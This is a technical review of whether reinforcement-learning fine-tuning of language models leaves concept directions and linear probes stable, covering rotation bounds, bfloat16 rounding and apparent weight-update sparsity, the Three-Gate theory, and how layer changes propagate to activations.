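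A constant vector added to the activations cancels out of every mean difference at the point where it is added, so reinforcement learning could in principle produce most of its benefit without rotating any concept direction there. The vector may not cancel later in the model because, as Meral and colleagues explain, attention, normalisation and MLP layers mix it with activations that depend on the prompt.

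The result also doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself shifts all activations equally. A weight update normally shifts activations differently for each input, since Δ*W h* depends on *h*. When Meral and colleagues averaged the activation changes caused by training and added the average to the original model, they recovered only 12% to 79% of the gain in the image models. The fitted vectors produce a similar result in a different way.

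The form of a gradient update suggests why much of the movement might nevertheless be shared. For a single training example with incoming activation *h*, Yang and colleagues write a step of plain gradient descent as

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, h^{\top}$$

where η is the learning rate and *g* is the gradient at the matrix's output. Such an update has rank one and lines up perfectly with *h*, so for that example the output changes by the full amount that the spectral norm allows. For another input *x*, with incoming activation *h*(*x*), the output moves by −η*g* times the dot product *h* · *h*(*x*). The concept direction therefore changes by

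$$d' - d = -\eta\, g\,\bigl(h \cdot (\bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B)\bigr)$$

In the earlier two-dimensional picture, the safe prompts sat at (−1, 20) and the unsafe ones at (1, 20). A training example at (0, 20) has a dot product of 400 with both, so both groups move equally and the concept direction doesn't change. For a training example at (1, 20), the dot products are 399 and 401, so the two shifts differ by only 0.5%. Nearly all of the movement is shared because all the prompts have the same large second coordinate. This is only an intuition about a single step, since reinforcement learning adds up many steps over many examples and Adam rescales the entries. But it shows that a training example turns a concept direction only to the extent that its activation overlaps with the concept difference.

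### How far the direction could turn

Suppose every activation has length *L*, training moves each one by at most ε*L*, and the two class averages are ρ*L* apart. Each average can then move by at most ε*L*, so their difference can change by at most 2ε*L*, which happens when both move the full ε*L* in opposite directions.

Now draw *d* as an arrow of length ρ*L* and put a ball of radius 2ε*L* around its tip. The tip of the new direction *d′* must lie somewhere in that ball. The arrow that turns furthest just touches the ball's edge, where it forms a right angle with the ball's radius. In the resulting right triangle, *d* is the longest side and 2ε*L* is the side opposite the angle θ between the two arrows, so

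$$\sin\theta \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\rho} \qquad \text{if } 2\varepsilon < \rho$$

Activations moved by at most ε = 1.8% in the reinforcement learning checkpoints Tsatsos examined. With that value and ρ = 10%, as in the two-dimensional picture, sin θ can be as large as 0.36, so the direction could turn by about 21 degrees.

This is a worst case that occurs only if the averages of the two groups move as far as the limit allows, in exactly opposite directions, and nearly at right angles to *d*. But it would be hard to detect from activation drift, because an activation that moves by 1.8% of its length still has a cosine of at least 0.9998 with the original.

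The bound depends heavily on how far apart the classes are. If activations move by 1.8%, the concept direction can turn by at most about 10 degrees when the classes differ by 20%, and by up to 46 degrees when they differ by 5%. When they differ by 3.6% or less, there is no limit, because the movement could cancel or reverse the original difference. Activation movement of 1.8% is therefore reassuring for a concept with widely separated classes, but much less so for one whose classes are close together.

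Classical theorems about matrices have a similar form. *The Path Not Taken* applies one of them, Wedin's theorem, to the strongest singular directions of a weight matrix. If γ is the gap between the last singular value in the chosen group and the next one, the angle of rotation satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2}{\gamma}$$

The number of changed entries doesn't appear in it. Vu (2010), in *Singular vectors under random perturbation*, gives an example of what happens when the gap is small:

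$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.001 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.999 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.001 & 0.001 \\ 0.001 & 0.001 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.001 \\ 0.001 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

No entry changes by more than 0.001, but the singular vectors turn by 45 degrees. They would turn just as far if we replaced 0.001 with 0.000001 throughout, because the gap between the singular values would shrink along with the change.

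*Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a sharper version of a closely related theorem by Davis and Kahan. Its bound uses the size of the change's effect on the chosen directions instead of the size of the whole change, so alignment matters here too. None of these theorems directly limits how far a concept direction turns, because singular vectors describe a weight matrix, while concept directions describe differences between activations. A small rotation of the weights' main directions therefore isn't enough to show that a concept direction rotated only slightly.

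### Why typical updates may be far from the worst case

The classical bounds have to cover every possible change, including one designed to turn a concept direction as far as possible. The best reply is that reinforcement learning updates aren't designed to do that. Vu shows that much tighter bounds hold for random changes to low-rank matrices.

Random movement doesn't by itself keep the concept direction in place, because the two classes can still move differently on average. Suppose training moves each of the 450 XSTest prompts by 1.8% of its activation's length, each in its own random direction. Most of the movement averages out within each class, so if the class averages differ by 10% of that length, the concept direction turns by only about 1 degree. But if all the unsafe prompts move together in one random direction, and all the safe prompts in another, the movement doesn't average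 out. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to each other and to *d*, so the concept direction turns by about 14 degrees.

The old probe is less affected, because its score depends only on movement along its own weight vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random movement has only a small component along any fixed vector. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a study of how traits pass from one language model to another, found that the absolute cosine between a random vector and a concept direction averaged 0.013. In the 14-degree example, the two averages shift relative to each other by about 2.5% of the activations' length, so a cosine of 0.013 would change the old probe's separation by only about 0.3%.

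Directions from real activations are less random than that, however. When the same study built control directions from real activations, using a contrast unrelated to the trait, their cosines averaged 0.108 at one layer and reached 0.368. At a cosine of 0.108, the old probe's separation would change by nearly 3%, which is still small.

Reinforcement learning can also push activations along a concept that helps earn reward. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models, which can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. They trained the models with GRPO only in the direct mode, then compared the change in activations with the parent's "think direction", the difference between its activations in the two modes. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the cosine between the change and the think direction reached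 0.70. The part of the change along the think direction was 56% as long as the difference between the modes, and the part at right angles to it was 58% as long.

A cosine of 0.70 is far too high to arise by chance in a space with this many dimensions. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the reward, because among answers to the same question, GRPO favoured those that looked more like the parent's long reasoning. They trained a small set of added low-rank matrices instead of the full weights, so the experiment doesn't test sparse updates. The high cosine doesn't show that the think direction itself turned, because a shift along a direction can leave the direction unchanged. But the shift could cause a probe for long reasoning with a fixed threshold to flag direct answers by mistake. Random movement is therefore a more plausible assumption for concepts unrelated to the reward than for those that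 help the model earn it.

Measured changes can be much smaller than the bound allows. In the checkpoints where Tsatsos found movements of up to 1.8%, the safety direction turned by less than 3 degrees (the cosine between old and new was at least 0.999). *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) likewise found consistently small angles between the main features of parent models and those of their RLVR-trained versions. But small turns aren't guaranteed, since Nabi measured a much larger one after GRPO.

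## Is the sparsity a fact about learning or about number storage?

The number of changed weights doesn't determine how far a concept direction turns, and researchers also dispute the number itself. Most published counts come from weights stored in bfloat16, a format too coarse to record most individual reinforcement learning updates. A weight that looks unchanged may have moved during training and then been rounded back to its old value. If this is true of most unchanged weights, the sparsity reflects how the numbers are stored at least as much as what the model learned.

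### How bfloat16 rounds a weight

Bfloat16 uses one bit for the sign of a number, eight for its power of two, and seven for its position between that power of two and the next. Seven bits allow 128 evenly spaced values, so for numbers between 2<sup>e</sup> and 2<sup>e+1</sup> the spacing is

$$\frac{2^{e}}{128} = 2^{\,e-7}$$

Just above 1.0, the spacing between storable values is about 0.0078. Rounding picks the nearest storable value, so a weight of exactly 1.0 has to rise by about 0.0039, half the spacing, before its stored value changes. Below 1.0 the values are twice as close together, so a fall of about 0.002 is enough. A weight of 0.01 lies between 2<sup>−7</sup> and 2<sup>−6</sup>, where the spacing is about 0.00006, so it only has to move by about 0.00003.

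The runs in *The Path Not Taken* used a learning rate of one millionth, and a single Adam step moves a weight by roughly that much at most. The table shows how many such steps in the same direction it takes to change a weight's stored value. If the steps point in random directions, the distance covered grows only with the square root of their number, so it takes the square of the number in the previous column.

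| Weight near | Movement needed | Steps in a constant direction | Steps in random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (rising) | 0.0039 | 3,900 | 15 million |
| 0.1 | 0.00024 | 240 | 60,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 30 | 930 |
| 0.001 | 0.000004 | 4 | 15 |

This may be why normalisation layers look untouched. They multiply each coordinate of a vector by a learned gain, which is often near 1. *Sparsity Curse* found that RLVR almost never changed these layers, as Mukherjee and colleagues had earlier found. A gain near 1 needs about 3,900 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes, against 30 for a weight near 0.01, and many runs are shorter than 3,900 steps. The gains could be moving as much as other weights without the saved file showing it. This explanation rests on a calculation, and testing it would require storing the gains at higher precision.

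### What happens at higher precision

Many training programs keep two copies of the weights. The optimizer updates a master copy in float32, and the program rounds this copy to bfloat16 to run the model. Float32 values are about 65,000 times closer together than bfloat16 values, so the master copy can keep a step that is too small to change the bfloat16 copy, and later steps add to it.

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the same GRPO run of a 30-billion-parameter model in four number formats. On average, an update changed 99.5% of the weights in float32, 2.4% in float16 (a 16-bit format with finer spacing than bfloat16), 0.6% in bfloat16 and 0.07% in an 8-bit format.

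Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models from three families with GRPO. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. They calculated from the sizes of the weights and the largest step Adam can take that rounding alone would leave 95% to 98% of the values unchanged.

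These figures describe single steps, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues compared the start of training with the end, and small steps can add up in between. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whole training runs by repeating their bfloat16 training in float32. The models performed identically, but the float32 updates had no sparsity. The updates were full-rank with every algorithm they tried. They give this result in a few sentences without figures, so it needed a replication.

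In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on school mathematics for 150 steps at three learning rates, keeping a float32 master copy of the weights. At the end, 0% of the weights were unchanged. In similar runs of supervised fine-tuning and DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, about 4% were unchanged, and these belonged to vocabulary entries that the model never uses.

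Shiromani also reproduced the sparsity of a released model. He repeated the published DPO training of OLMo-2-1B from the same parent model, keeping a float32 master copy of the weights, then rounded the result to bfloat16. In two runs, 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights matched the parent exactly, compared with 47.9% in the released model. In his other DPO runs with a float32 copy, almost all weights had changed before rounding, so rounding probably accounts for nearly all of the matching weights here.

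Some training programs have no master copy and update the bfloat16 weights directly. A step too small to change the stored value is then lost, however often the optimizer repeats it. In Shiromani's experiments, supervised fine-tuning at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ left 99% of the weights unchanged without a master copy and 0% with one. So supervised fine-tuning, which usually changes nearly every weight, can produce a sparser update than Mukherjee and colleagues found in any of their reinforcement learning models. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) describes the same problem in models that control robots. In one of them, a step of 0.00001 leaves 88% of the weights in the part that produces actions unchanged.

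### A recount

*The Path Not Taken* criticises Mukherjee and colleagues' fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵. With this tolerance, the weights 0.000001 and 0.000002 count as equal, although one is twice the other and more than a hundred storable values lie between them. Any weight below about 0.002 can change to the next storable value and still count as unchanged.

The paper adds that the rule can also understate sparsity. The numbers 1024.001 and 1024.002 differ by more than 10⁻⁵, so the rule counts them as different, but they round to the same bfloat16 value. This can't happen when both models are already in bfloat16, because any two stored values that differ are different bfloat16 values. For most released models, a fixed tolerance can therefore only overstate sparsity. This fits the earlier finding that every model's sparsity fell when Mukherjee and colleagues tightened the tolerance.

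*The Path Not Taken* instead treats a weight *w* and its trained value *w′* as equal if

$$|w' - w| \le 0.001 \times \max(|w|, |w'|)$$

Two different bfloat16 values always differ by at least about 0.4% of the larger one, so a pair passes this test only if the stored values are identical. The recount covered public models, including these:

| Parent | Trained model | Method | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
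| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-think-SFT | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | GRPO | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | GRPO | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL v2 | REINFORCE++ | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL-A3B | GRPO | 91.7% |

Across the whole set, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8%. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged, although several of its percentages are lower than earlier ones. Yu and colleagues, for example, had reported 77.9% for DeepScaleR. The difference presumably comes from the rule for counting a weight as unchanged.

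In an exact comparison of other public models, Shiromani similarly found that 53% to 79% of the weights were unchanged after RLVR. For the DPO stage of Tulu 3 8B he found 76%, the same figure Mukherjee and colleagues got at their strictest tolerance. So researchers now largely agree on how many stored values change but still disagree about why.

### Why precision can't be the whole explanation

*The Path Not Taken* tested the effect of rounding by raising the learning rate so that more steps would be large enough to change a stored value. The sparsity largely disappeared, which counts against the idea that the unchanged weights had no gradient.

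But the paper also argues that precision alone can't explain the sparsity. The training program in its experiments keeps the optimizer's running averages and gradient sums in 32 bits, so small steps aren't lost. A weight that still has its old value after a long run must have moved very little in total. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning consistently favors some parts of the model over others when it makes larger changes.

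The first part of this argument is right. A thousand steps of one millionth in the same direction add up to 0.001, which is enough to change the stored value of any weight below 0.5 after rounding. According to *AuroraRL* (2026), most weights in Qwen3-8B are between 0.001 and 0.1 in size, so nearly every weight would change if the steps lined up. If the steps point in random directions, a weight typically moves by about 0.00003, which is enough to change only weights below about 0.016.

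Sparsity after a long run therefore does reflect learning, because it means that the steps mostly cancel out. This agrees with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that each new gradient in reinforcement learning is almost unrelated to the earlier ones. However, cancellation alone could produce the sparsity, so the claim that training favors particular regions of the network needs separate evidence.

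The learning rate also explains part of the contrast with supervised fine-tuning. Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs became unstable at learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶, while supervised fine-tuning typically uses higher rates. Developers keep reinforcement learning stable by using small steps, which bfloat16 is more likely to round away.

### The three-part theory

*The Path Not Taken* explains the bias with what it calls the Three-Gate Theory.

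The opening part concerns the model's outputs. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and usually clips large changes in probability, so each step changes the output distribution only slightly. The usual measure of that change is the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. If a step Δ has a KL divergence of at most *K*, then approximately

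$$\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

where μ is a lower limit on how sensitive the outputs are to weight changes in the directions that the step can take.

The pretrained model's geometry makes its outputs very sensitive to some combinations of weight changes and barely sensitive to others. A step with a limited KL divergence should go mostly in the insensitive directions, which the theory places away from the strongest singular directions of each weight matrix. The paper calls such updates "off-principal". Finally, bfloat16 rounds away small changes in the regions where reinforcement learning moves the weights least, which makes an uneven update look sparse.

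If updates go in insensitive directions, the bound is weakest where it matters most to the theory, because μ is small in those directions and a value of μ 100 times smaller allows a step ten times as long. The bound also covers only one step, and in one of the paper's runs the KL divergence from the original model rose steadily throughout training. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) also points out that the theory's guarantees depend on assumptions about local curvature and singular values.

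### The evidence for preferred regions

The paper's main evidence is that different runs tend to change the same weights. It compared five models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different data and algorithms. In one transformer block, of the weights that at least one run in a pair changed, both runs changed 55% to 60%, depending on the matrix. If the runs had changed weights independently, the overlap would have been 37% to 47%. The changed weights also formed stripes along the rows of attention's query, key and value matrices and along the columns of its output matrix. In a separate run, the stripes appeared early and stayed in place as more weights changed.

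Rounding alone could produce some of this overlap. All five models began with the same weights, and a much smaller update is enough to change the stored value of a small weight, so the same small weights should tend to change in every run. The chance figures don't account for this, since they use only the total share of weights that changed. The paper reports that the changed weights included more small weights than chance would predict.

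The same problem affects a result from Hu and colleagues. By the tenth update of their run, about three quarters of the weights that changed had also changed at an earlier update. They read this as a sign of a persistent set of active weights. Number storage could also explain the overlap, because the smallest weights can change value at almost every step and a weight close to a rounding boundary can cross it repeatedly.

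It also complicates the experiment with two rearranged layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, where the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance. In one layer the researchers rotated the coordinates inside the attention heads, and in the other they also reordered the heads. *The Path Not Taken* calls the result strong causal evidence that the model's geometry steers the updates. But reordering the heads moves their weights to new positions, so the positions would stop matching even if training changed the same weights. The rotation is a better test, but it also changes which individual weights are small, so the result is consistent with both the geometry explanation and the number-storage explanation.

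Training only some of the weights gives more direct evidence. The paper called a weight "principal" if it was among the largest entries in a version of the weight matrix rebuilt from only its strongest singular components. After 320 steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 57.4% on four sets of mathematics problems when training could change all the weights in its linear layers, 53.8% when it could change only the principal half, and 55.4% when it could change only the other half. After 500 steps, the scores were 58.6%, 55.4% and 56.9%. Training the non-principal half scored about 1.5 points higher than training the principal half, a small gap that favours the theory.

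Zhang and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original sparsity study, defend a different version of the claim. They accept that precision and the choice of optimizer affect sparsity, but argue that learning is concentrated in certain weights before any rounding takes place. Their measure is the diagonal Fisher information, which is the average squared effect of a weight on the log-probability of the model's own answers:

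$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x*. They prove that the expected gradient *g*<sub>i</sub> in reinforcement learning satisfies

$$|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\,\sqrt{F_i}$$

where Var(*r*) is the variance of the reward among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. With rewards of 0 and 1 this variance is at most 0.25, so the gradient is at most half the square root of *F*<sub>i</sub>. A weight that barely affects the probabilities of the model's own answers can't have a large expected gradient, whatever the reward.

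In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the 1% of weights with the highest *F* contained 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients. Training only the top 0.1% by *F*, chosen before training began, gave 85% of the improvement from training all the weights, and training the top 5% gave 99%. Random subsets of the same size did much worse. These results don't depend on counting bfloat16 values, so they are the best evidence here that the concentration is partly a fact about learning.

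They still don't show that the model has to learn through those weights. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) found that training only a random subset of the weights was enough for RLVR, and that many different subsets worked. Adam also enlarges the steps for weights with small gradients, so a concentrated gradient doesn't by itself produce a concentrated update.

### Changes that bfloat16 doesn't record can matter

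The changes that rounding removes can be important, so the bfloat16 count may not be a fair guide to what training did. In one experiment in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) applied a single optimizer step at a learning rate of one millionth and tested the model on 64 logic puzzles. In float32, its score rose from 17% to 84%. The bfloat16 copy scored 19% and stayed there for three steps. A jump that large after one step may come from something simple, such as learning the answer format, but almost all the changes that produced it were too small for bfloat16 to record.

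They also compared the float32 master copy with its own bfloat16 copy later in training. In a programming run, the bfloat16 copy solved 59.8% of the test problems after about 100 steps, while the master copy solved 9.1%. The two models are identical by the recount's test because every weight in the master copy rounds to the matching weight in the bfloat16 copy. The gap was at least 12 percentage points at some checkpoint in five of nine runs, and in two it remained at the end.

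Gao and Gao explain that training uses the bfloat16 copy to generate answers and compute gradients, but applies the updates to the master copy. Training therefore never tests the part of the master copy that rounding removes. Rounding can hide a change of up to about 0.4% in each weight, and so an update with a norm of up to about 0.4% of the weights' norm. That is more than five times the 0.07% that Yu and colleagues measured for the visible update in DeepScaleR.

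Rounding doesn't always have such a large effect. When Shiromani rounded his repeated DPO runs, his measure of how strongly the update affected the model's next-token probabilities changed by only 3%. However, he used fixed text, while Gao and Gao scored long answers that the models wrote themselves, where small differences can build up from token to token.

Numerical format therefore matters when using a probe. If someone tests a probe on the bfloat16 copy and then deploys the master copy in float16, the deployed model may behave quite differently from the one they tested, even though no weights would count as changed in bfloat16.

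### What the argument for stability can still use

In a released bfloat16 model, the unchanged weights are exactly the same as before, because the file doesn't contain the changes that rounding removed. But Shenfeld and colleagues trained equally good models in float32, and the sparsity disappeared. If sparsity kept concept directions in place, the directions should be less stable in the float32 models, even though the training was otherwise the same. Nothing about how concept directions work gives a reason to expect that. The number of unchanged weights depends too much on the number format for sparse updates to be evidence that probes will keep working.

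The size of the update is a better basis for the argument because it doesn't depend on deciding which tiny changes to count. In Shiromani's float32 GRPO runs, where every weight changed, the final update was only 0.03% to 0.23% of the norm of the parent model's weights. In the released Olmo 3 models, reinforcement learning directly from the base model moved the weights by 0.06% to 0.15%, while supervised fine-tuning moved them by about 15%.

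However, these small updates change the model's outputs far more than random updates of the same size do. Shiromani measured the change in next-token probabilities by KL divergence. For Olmo 3, the updates from reinforcement learning had about 400 to 1,500 times the effect of random ones, while those from supervised fine-tuning had about five times the effect. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the update's size, so by a rough calculation, the much smaller reinforcement learning updates still changed the outputs over 100 times less than supervised fine-tuning did.

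The location of the update might also help keep concept directions stable. *The Path Not Taken* compared the leading singular directions of each weight matrix before and after training, in models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. These directions rotated only slightly in reinforcement learning and much more in supervised fine-tuning, even for two 14-billion-parameter models with similar mathematics scores. The singular values also stayed almost the same. The pattern held for models trained as agents and for models trained on human preferences.

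This result is partly another consequence of size, since even a random update will hardly rotate the leading directions if it's small enough. Researchers would have to compare updates of equal norm to show that location matters separately. If reinforcement learning still rotated the leading directions less, concepts that depend on them would have some protection that doesn't come from the number format or the update's size.

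## How weight changes in attention, norms and MLPs reach the activations

An update to the attention weights can affect the activations quite differently from an update of the same size to an MLP. The effect on a probe also depends on how the layers between the update and the probe transform the change.

### Attention

An attention head compares the current token *t* with each token *s* up to and including itself. The query matrix *W*<sub>Q</sub> and the key matrix *W*<sub>K</sub> produce a score for each pair:

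$$a_{ts} = \frac{(W_Q n_t)\cdot(W_K n_s)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here *n* is the normalised residual stream and *d*<sub>k</sub> is the length of the query vector. A softmax function turns the scores into weights α that add up to 1, and the head then writes

$$o_t = \sum_s \alpha_{ts}\, W_O W_V\, n_s$$

where *W*<sub>V</sub> and *W*<sub>O</sub> are the value and output matrices.

Changing the query or key weights changes how much the head reads from each token. To first order,

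$$\Delta\alpha_{ts} = \alpha_{ts}\Bigl(\Delta a_{ts} - \sum_r \alpha_{tr}\,\Delta a_{tr}\Bigr)$$

If every attention score rises by the same amount, the head's attention doesn't change. If a head divides its attention equally between two tokens, raising one score by 0.1 changes the split from 50–50 to about 52.5–47.5. If the split is already 99–1, the same rise changes it only to about 99.1–0.9. A score change therefore tends to move some prompts more than others, with the largest effect where the head is close to evenly split. This uneven movement can turn a concept direction. For example, a head that attended slightly more to "kill" and less to "process" in "How can I kill a Python process?" could move this safe prompt towards the unsafe ones.

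If training changes only a head's query and key weights, the head can only mix the same vectors in new proportions. Changing the value or output weights changes the vectors themselves, even if the head still attends to the same tokens. The output matrix *W*<sub>O</sub> also confines each head's output to a subspace of the residual stream, and only a change to *W*<sub>O</sub> can move that subspace. In Llama-3.1-8B, the subspace has at most 128 dimensions, and the stream has 4,096.

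### Normalisation gains

Attention and MLP blocks don't read the raw residual stream. In most current models they read a version in which each coordinate has been divided by the vector's root-mean-square size and multiplied by a learned gain *g*:

$$n_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}$$

Changing one norm gain rescales one coordinate of the norm's output for every token. This is exactly equivalent to rescaling the matching column in each matrix that multiplies that output. In an attention block of Llama-3.1-8B, those columns contain 6,144 weights across the query, key and value matrices. The usual count of changed parameters can therefore be 1 or 6,144 for the same change in the model's behavior.

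So far this is only a possibility for language models. Mukherjee and colleagues found almost no stored change in the normalisation layers of released reinforcement learning checkpoints, though rounding to bfloat16 may have erased small changes.

Normalisation affects how other weight changes reach the activations, even if training leaves its gains unchanged. If training makes a residual vector 1% longer without changing its direction, normalisation divides out the extra length and the next block receives the same input as before. The longer vector would still affect a probe on the raw residual stream.

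### MLPs

Each hidden unit in an MLP block computes a number from the block's input, and the block adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number. A small weight change alters the output in two ways:

$$\Delta\mathrm{MLP} \approx W_2\bigl[\sigma'(W_1 n + b_1)\odot(\Delta W_1\, n)\bigr] + \Delta W_2\,\sigma(W_1 n + b_1)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and σ′ is the slope of the nonlinear function. The first term comes from changes in how strongly units fire, and the second from changes in what they output when they fire.

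With ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs, a small change to a unit's incoming weights has no effect on its output when its input is −5, but may switch it on for some prompts and not others when its input is −0.01. Current models mostly use smoother functions, so their units turn on gradually, but the effect still varies from prompt to prompt. If a unit fires mainly on harmful requests, changing its outgoing weights shifts the activations for those requests and leaves the activations for harmless ones nearly unchanged. This could rotate the concept direction even if only one column of one matrix had changed.

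Counting changed weights doesn't help distinguish these mechanisms, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that similar shares of weights changed in the attention and MLP matrices.

### Adding up the layers

Let *u*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*x*) be the change in what layer ℓ writes for input *x* when the layer has its new weights but still receives the parent model's activations. Later layers then receive a slightly different input and respond to it. If *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the matrix that describes how layer ℓ's output responds to a small change in its input, the total movement δ obeys

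$$\delta_\ell \approx (I + J_\ell)\,\delta_{\ell-1} + u_\ell$$

The identity matrix *I* is there because the residual stream carries earlier changes forward unaltered, and *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> adds the layer's reaction to them. Applying the rule repeatedly gives the movement at layer *L*:

$$\delta_L(x) \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (I+J_L)(I+J_{L-1})\cdots(I+J_{\ell+1})\,u_\ell(x)$$

This is a first-order formula. It leaves out the products of small changes, such as a layer's changed weights acting on its changed input.

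Suppose a model has 28 layers and a residual stream of constant length, and each layer's weight change moves the stream by another 0.1% of that length. The table's last column uses the earlier bound to limit how far a concept direction can turn when the class averages are 10% of the activation length apart.

| How the contributions combine | Total movement | Largest possible turn |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated directions: 0.1% × √28 | 0.5% | 6° |
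| Same direction: 0.1% × 28 | 2.8% | 34° |
| Same direction, and each later layer amplifies the movement by 5% | 5.8% | No limit |

The final figure is 0.1% × (1.05<sup>28</sup> − 1)/0.05. The weights in each layer have the same direct effect in all three cases, but the total movement differs by up to a factor of 11. Neither the number of changed weights nor the size of the update could distinguish the cases.

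The matrices *J* also depend on the input, so a shift that is the same for every prompt at one layer may differ between prompts at later layers and no longer cancel out of a concept direction.

### Reinforcement learning with very few trained parameters

To test how little of a model reinforcement learning needs to change, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze all the original weights and trained one vector per layer, which the model adds to the residual stream for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these vectors contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.0016% of the model's size. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same as when reinforcement learning could change every weight.

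So a model can keep all its original weights and still behave very differently. But the method didn't always match full training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 79.9% with the vectors, 85.4% with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and 86.5% with full training. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. A rank-one LoRA update has the form *b a*ᵀ, so it adds *b* multiplied by *a* · *n*. Meral and colleagues point out that this is a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. LoRA's higher score than the vectors suggests that some of the benefit of training comes from treating inputs differently.

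In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further. For each weight matrix, they took the strongest singular directions *U* and *V* with their singular values Σ, and set

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Bigl(\sum_i v_i P_i\Bigr)V^{\top}$$

The *P*s are fixed random matrices, and training changes only the numbers *v*, which many weight matrices can share. Reinforcement learning with 13 trained numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached 83%. Across six mathematics tests, reinforcement learning with 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full training.

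Although only thirteen numbers are trained, the formula can alter nearly every entry in every matrix it touches, so the update may be almost completely dense while having a rank of only two per matrix. It also acts on the strongest singular directions, which ordinary reinforcement learning seems to disturb very little, according to *The Path Not Taken*. Reinforcement learning can evidently still work when its updates are restricted to those directions.

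Morris and colleagues argue that training so few parameters can be enough because a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer. They also suggest that the model may already be able to solve the problems and only need to change its style, such as by writing longer answers. They tested only mathematics problems, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models.

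The evidence on rank is mixed. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, reports that LoRA can match full reinforcement learning even at the lowest ranks. But *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that this didn't carry over unchanged to its GRPO set-up, where high-rank adapters could suddenly collapse.

### What happens to a constant shift

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, studied what such vectors do inside a model. They trained one vector at a time, each at a different layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The best one raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 14.3% to 40.1%, compared with 43.8% for full training. Part of this gain came from less random sampling, since the original model already scored 24.8% when it always chose its most likely next token.

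At the layer where the model adds the vector, every token moves in the same direction. Sinii and colleagues measured the cosine between each token's movement and the average movement at later layers. It was at least 0.8 one layer later, then fell gradually, stayed above 0.3 and rose again towards the end. At a cosine of 0.8, the part of a token's movement at right angles to the average is 60% as long as the whole movement, and at 0.3 it is 95% as long. Movement that starts out the same for every token therefore comes to differ between tokens at later layers, though much of this difference might average out within a class of prompts.

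Normalisation can also matter. Vectors at two layers near the end of the network had accuracies of about 21%, far below those at neighbouring layers. Sinii and colleagues traced the problem to the normalisation step before a later attention block.

They also tested which part of the last block used a vector added just before that block. Adding the vector only to the queries or keys of any one head had little effect. Adding it after attention, where it still reached the MLP, preserved more than half of the gain, and adding it to the values of one particular head recovered the rest. The vector therefore worked mostly by changing what the MLP computed, without changing which tokens the heads attended to. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 70% of the gain also bypassed attention.

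Meral and colleagues found a different route in image models. When they made the image tokens attend to the original model's text keys and values, most of the gain from their fixed vectors disappeared. The same replacement removed most of the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning, so in that case the change did reach the output through attention.

A model's accuracy can change a lot without a large change in its concepts. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's accuracy gain. One could reasonably argue that reinforcement learning often changes how a model starts and organises its answers but leaves most of its concept directions stable.

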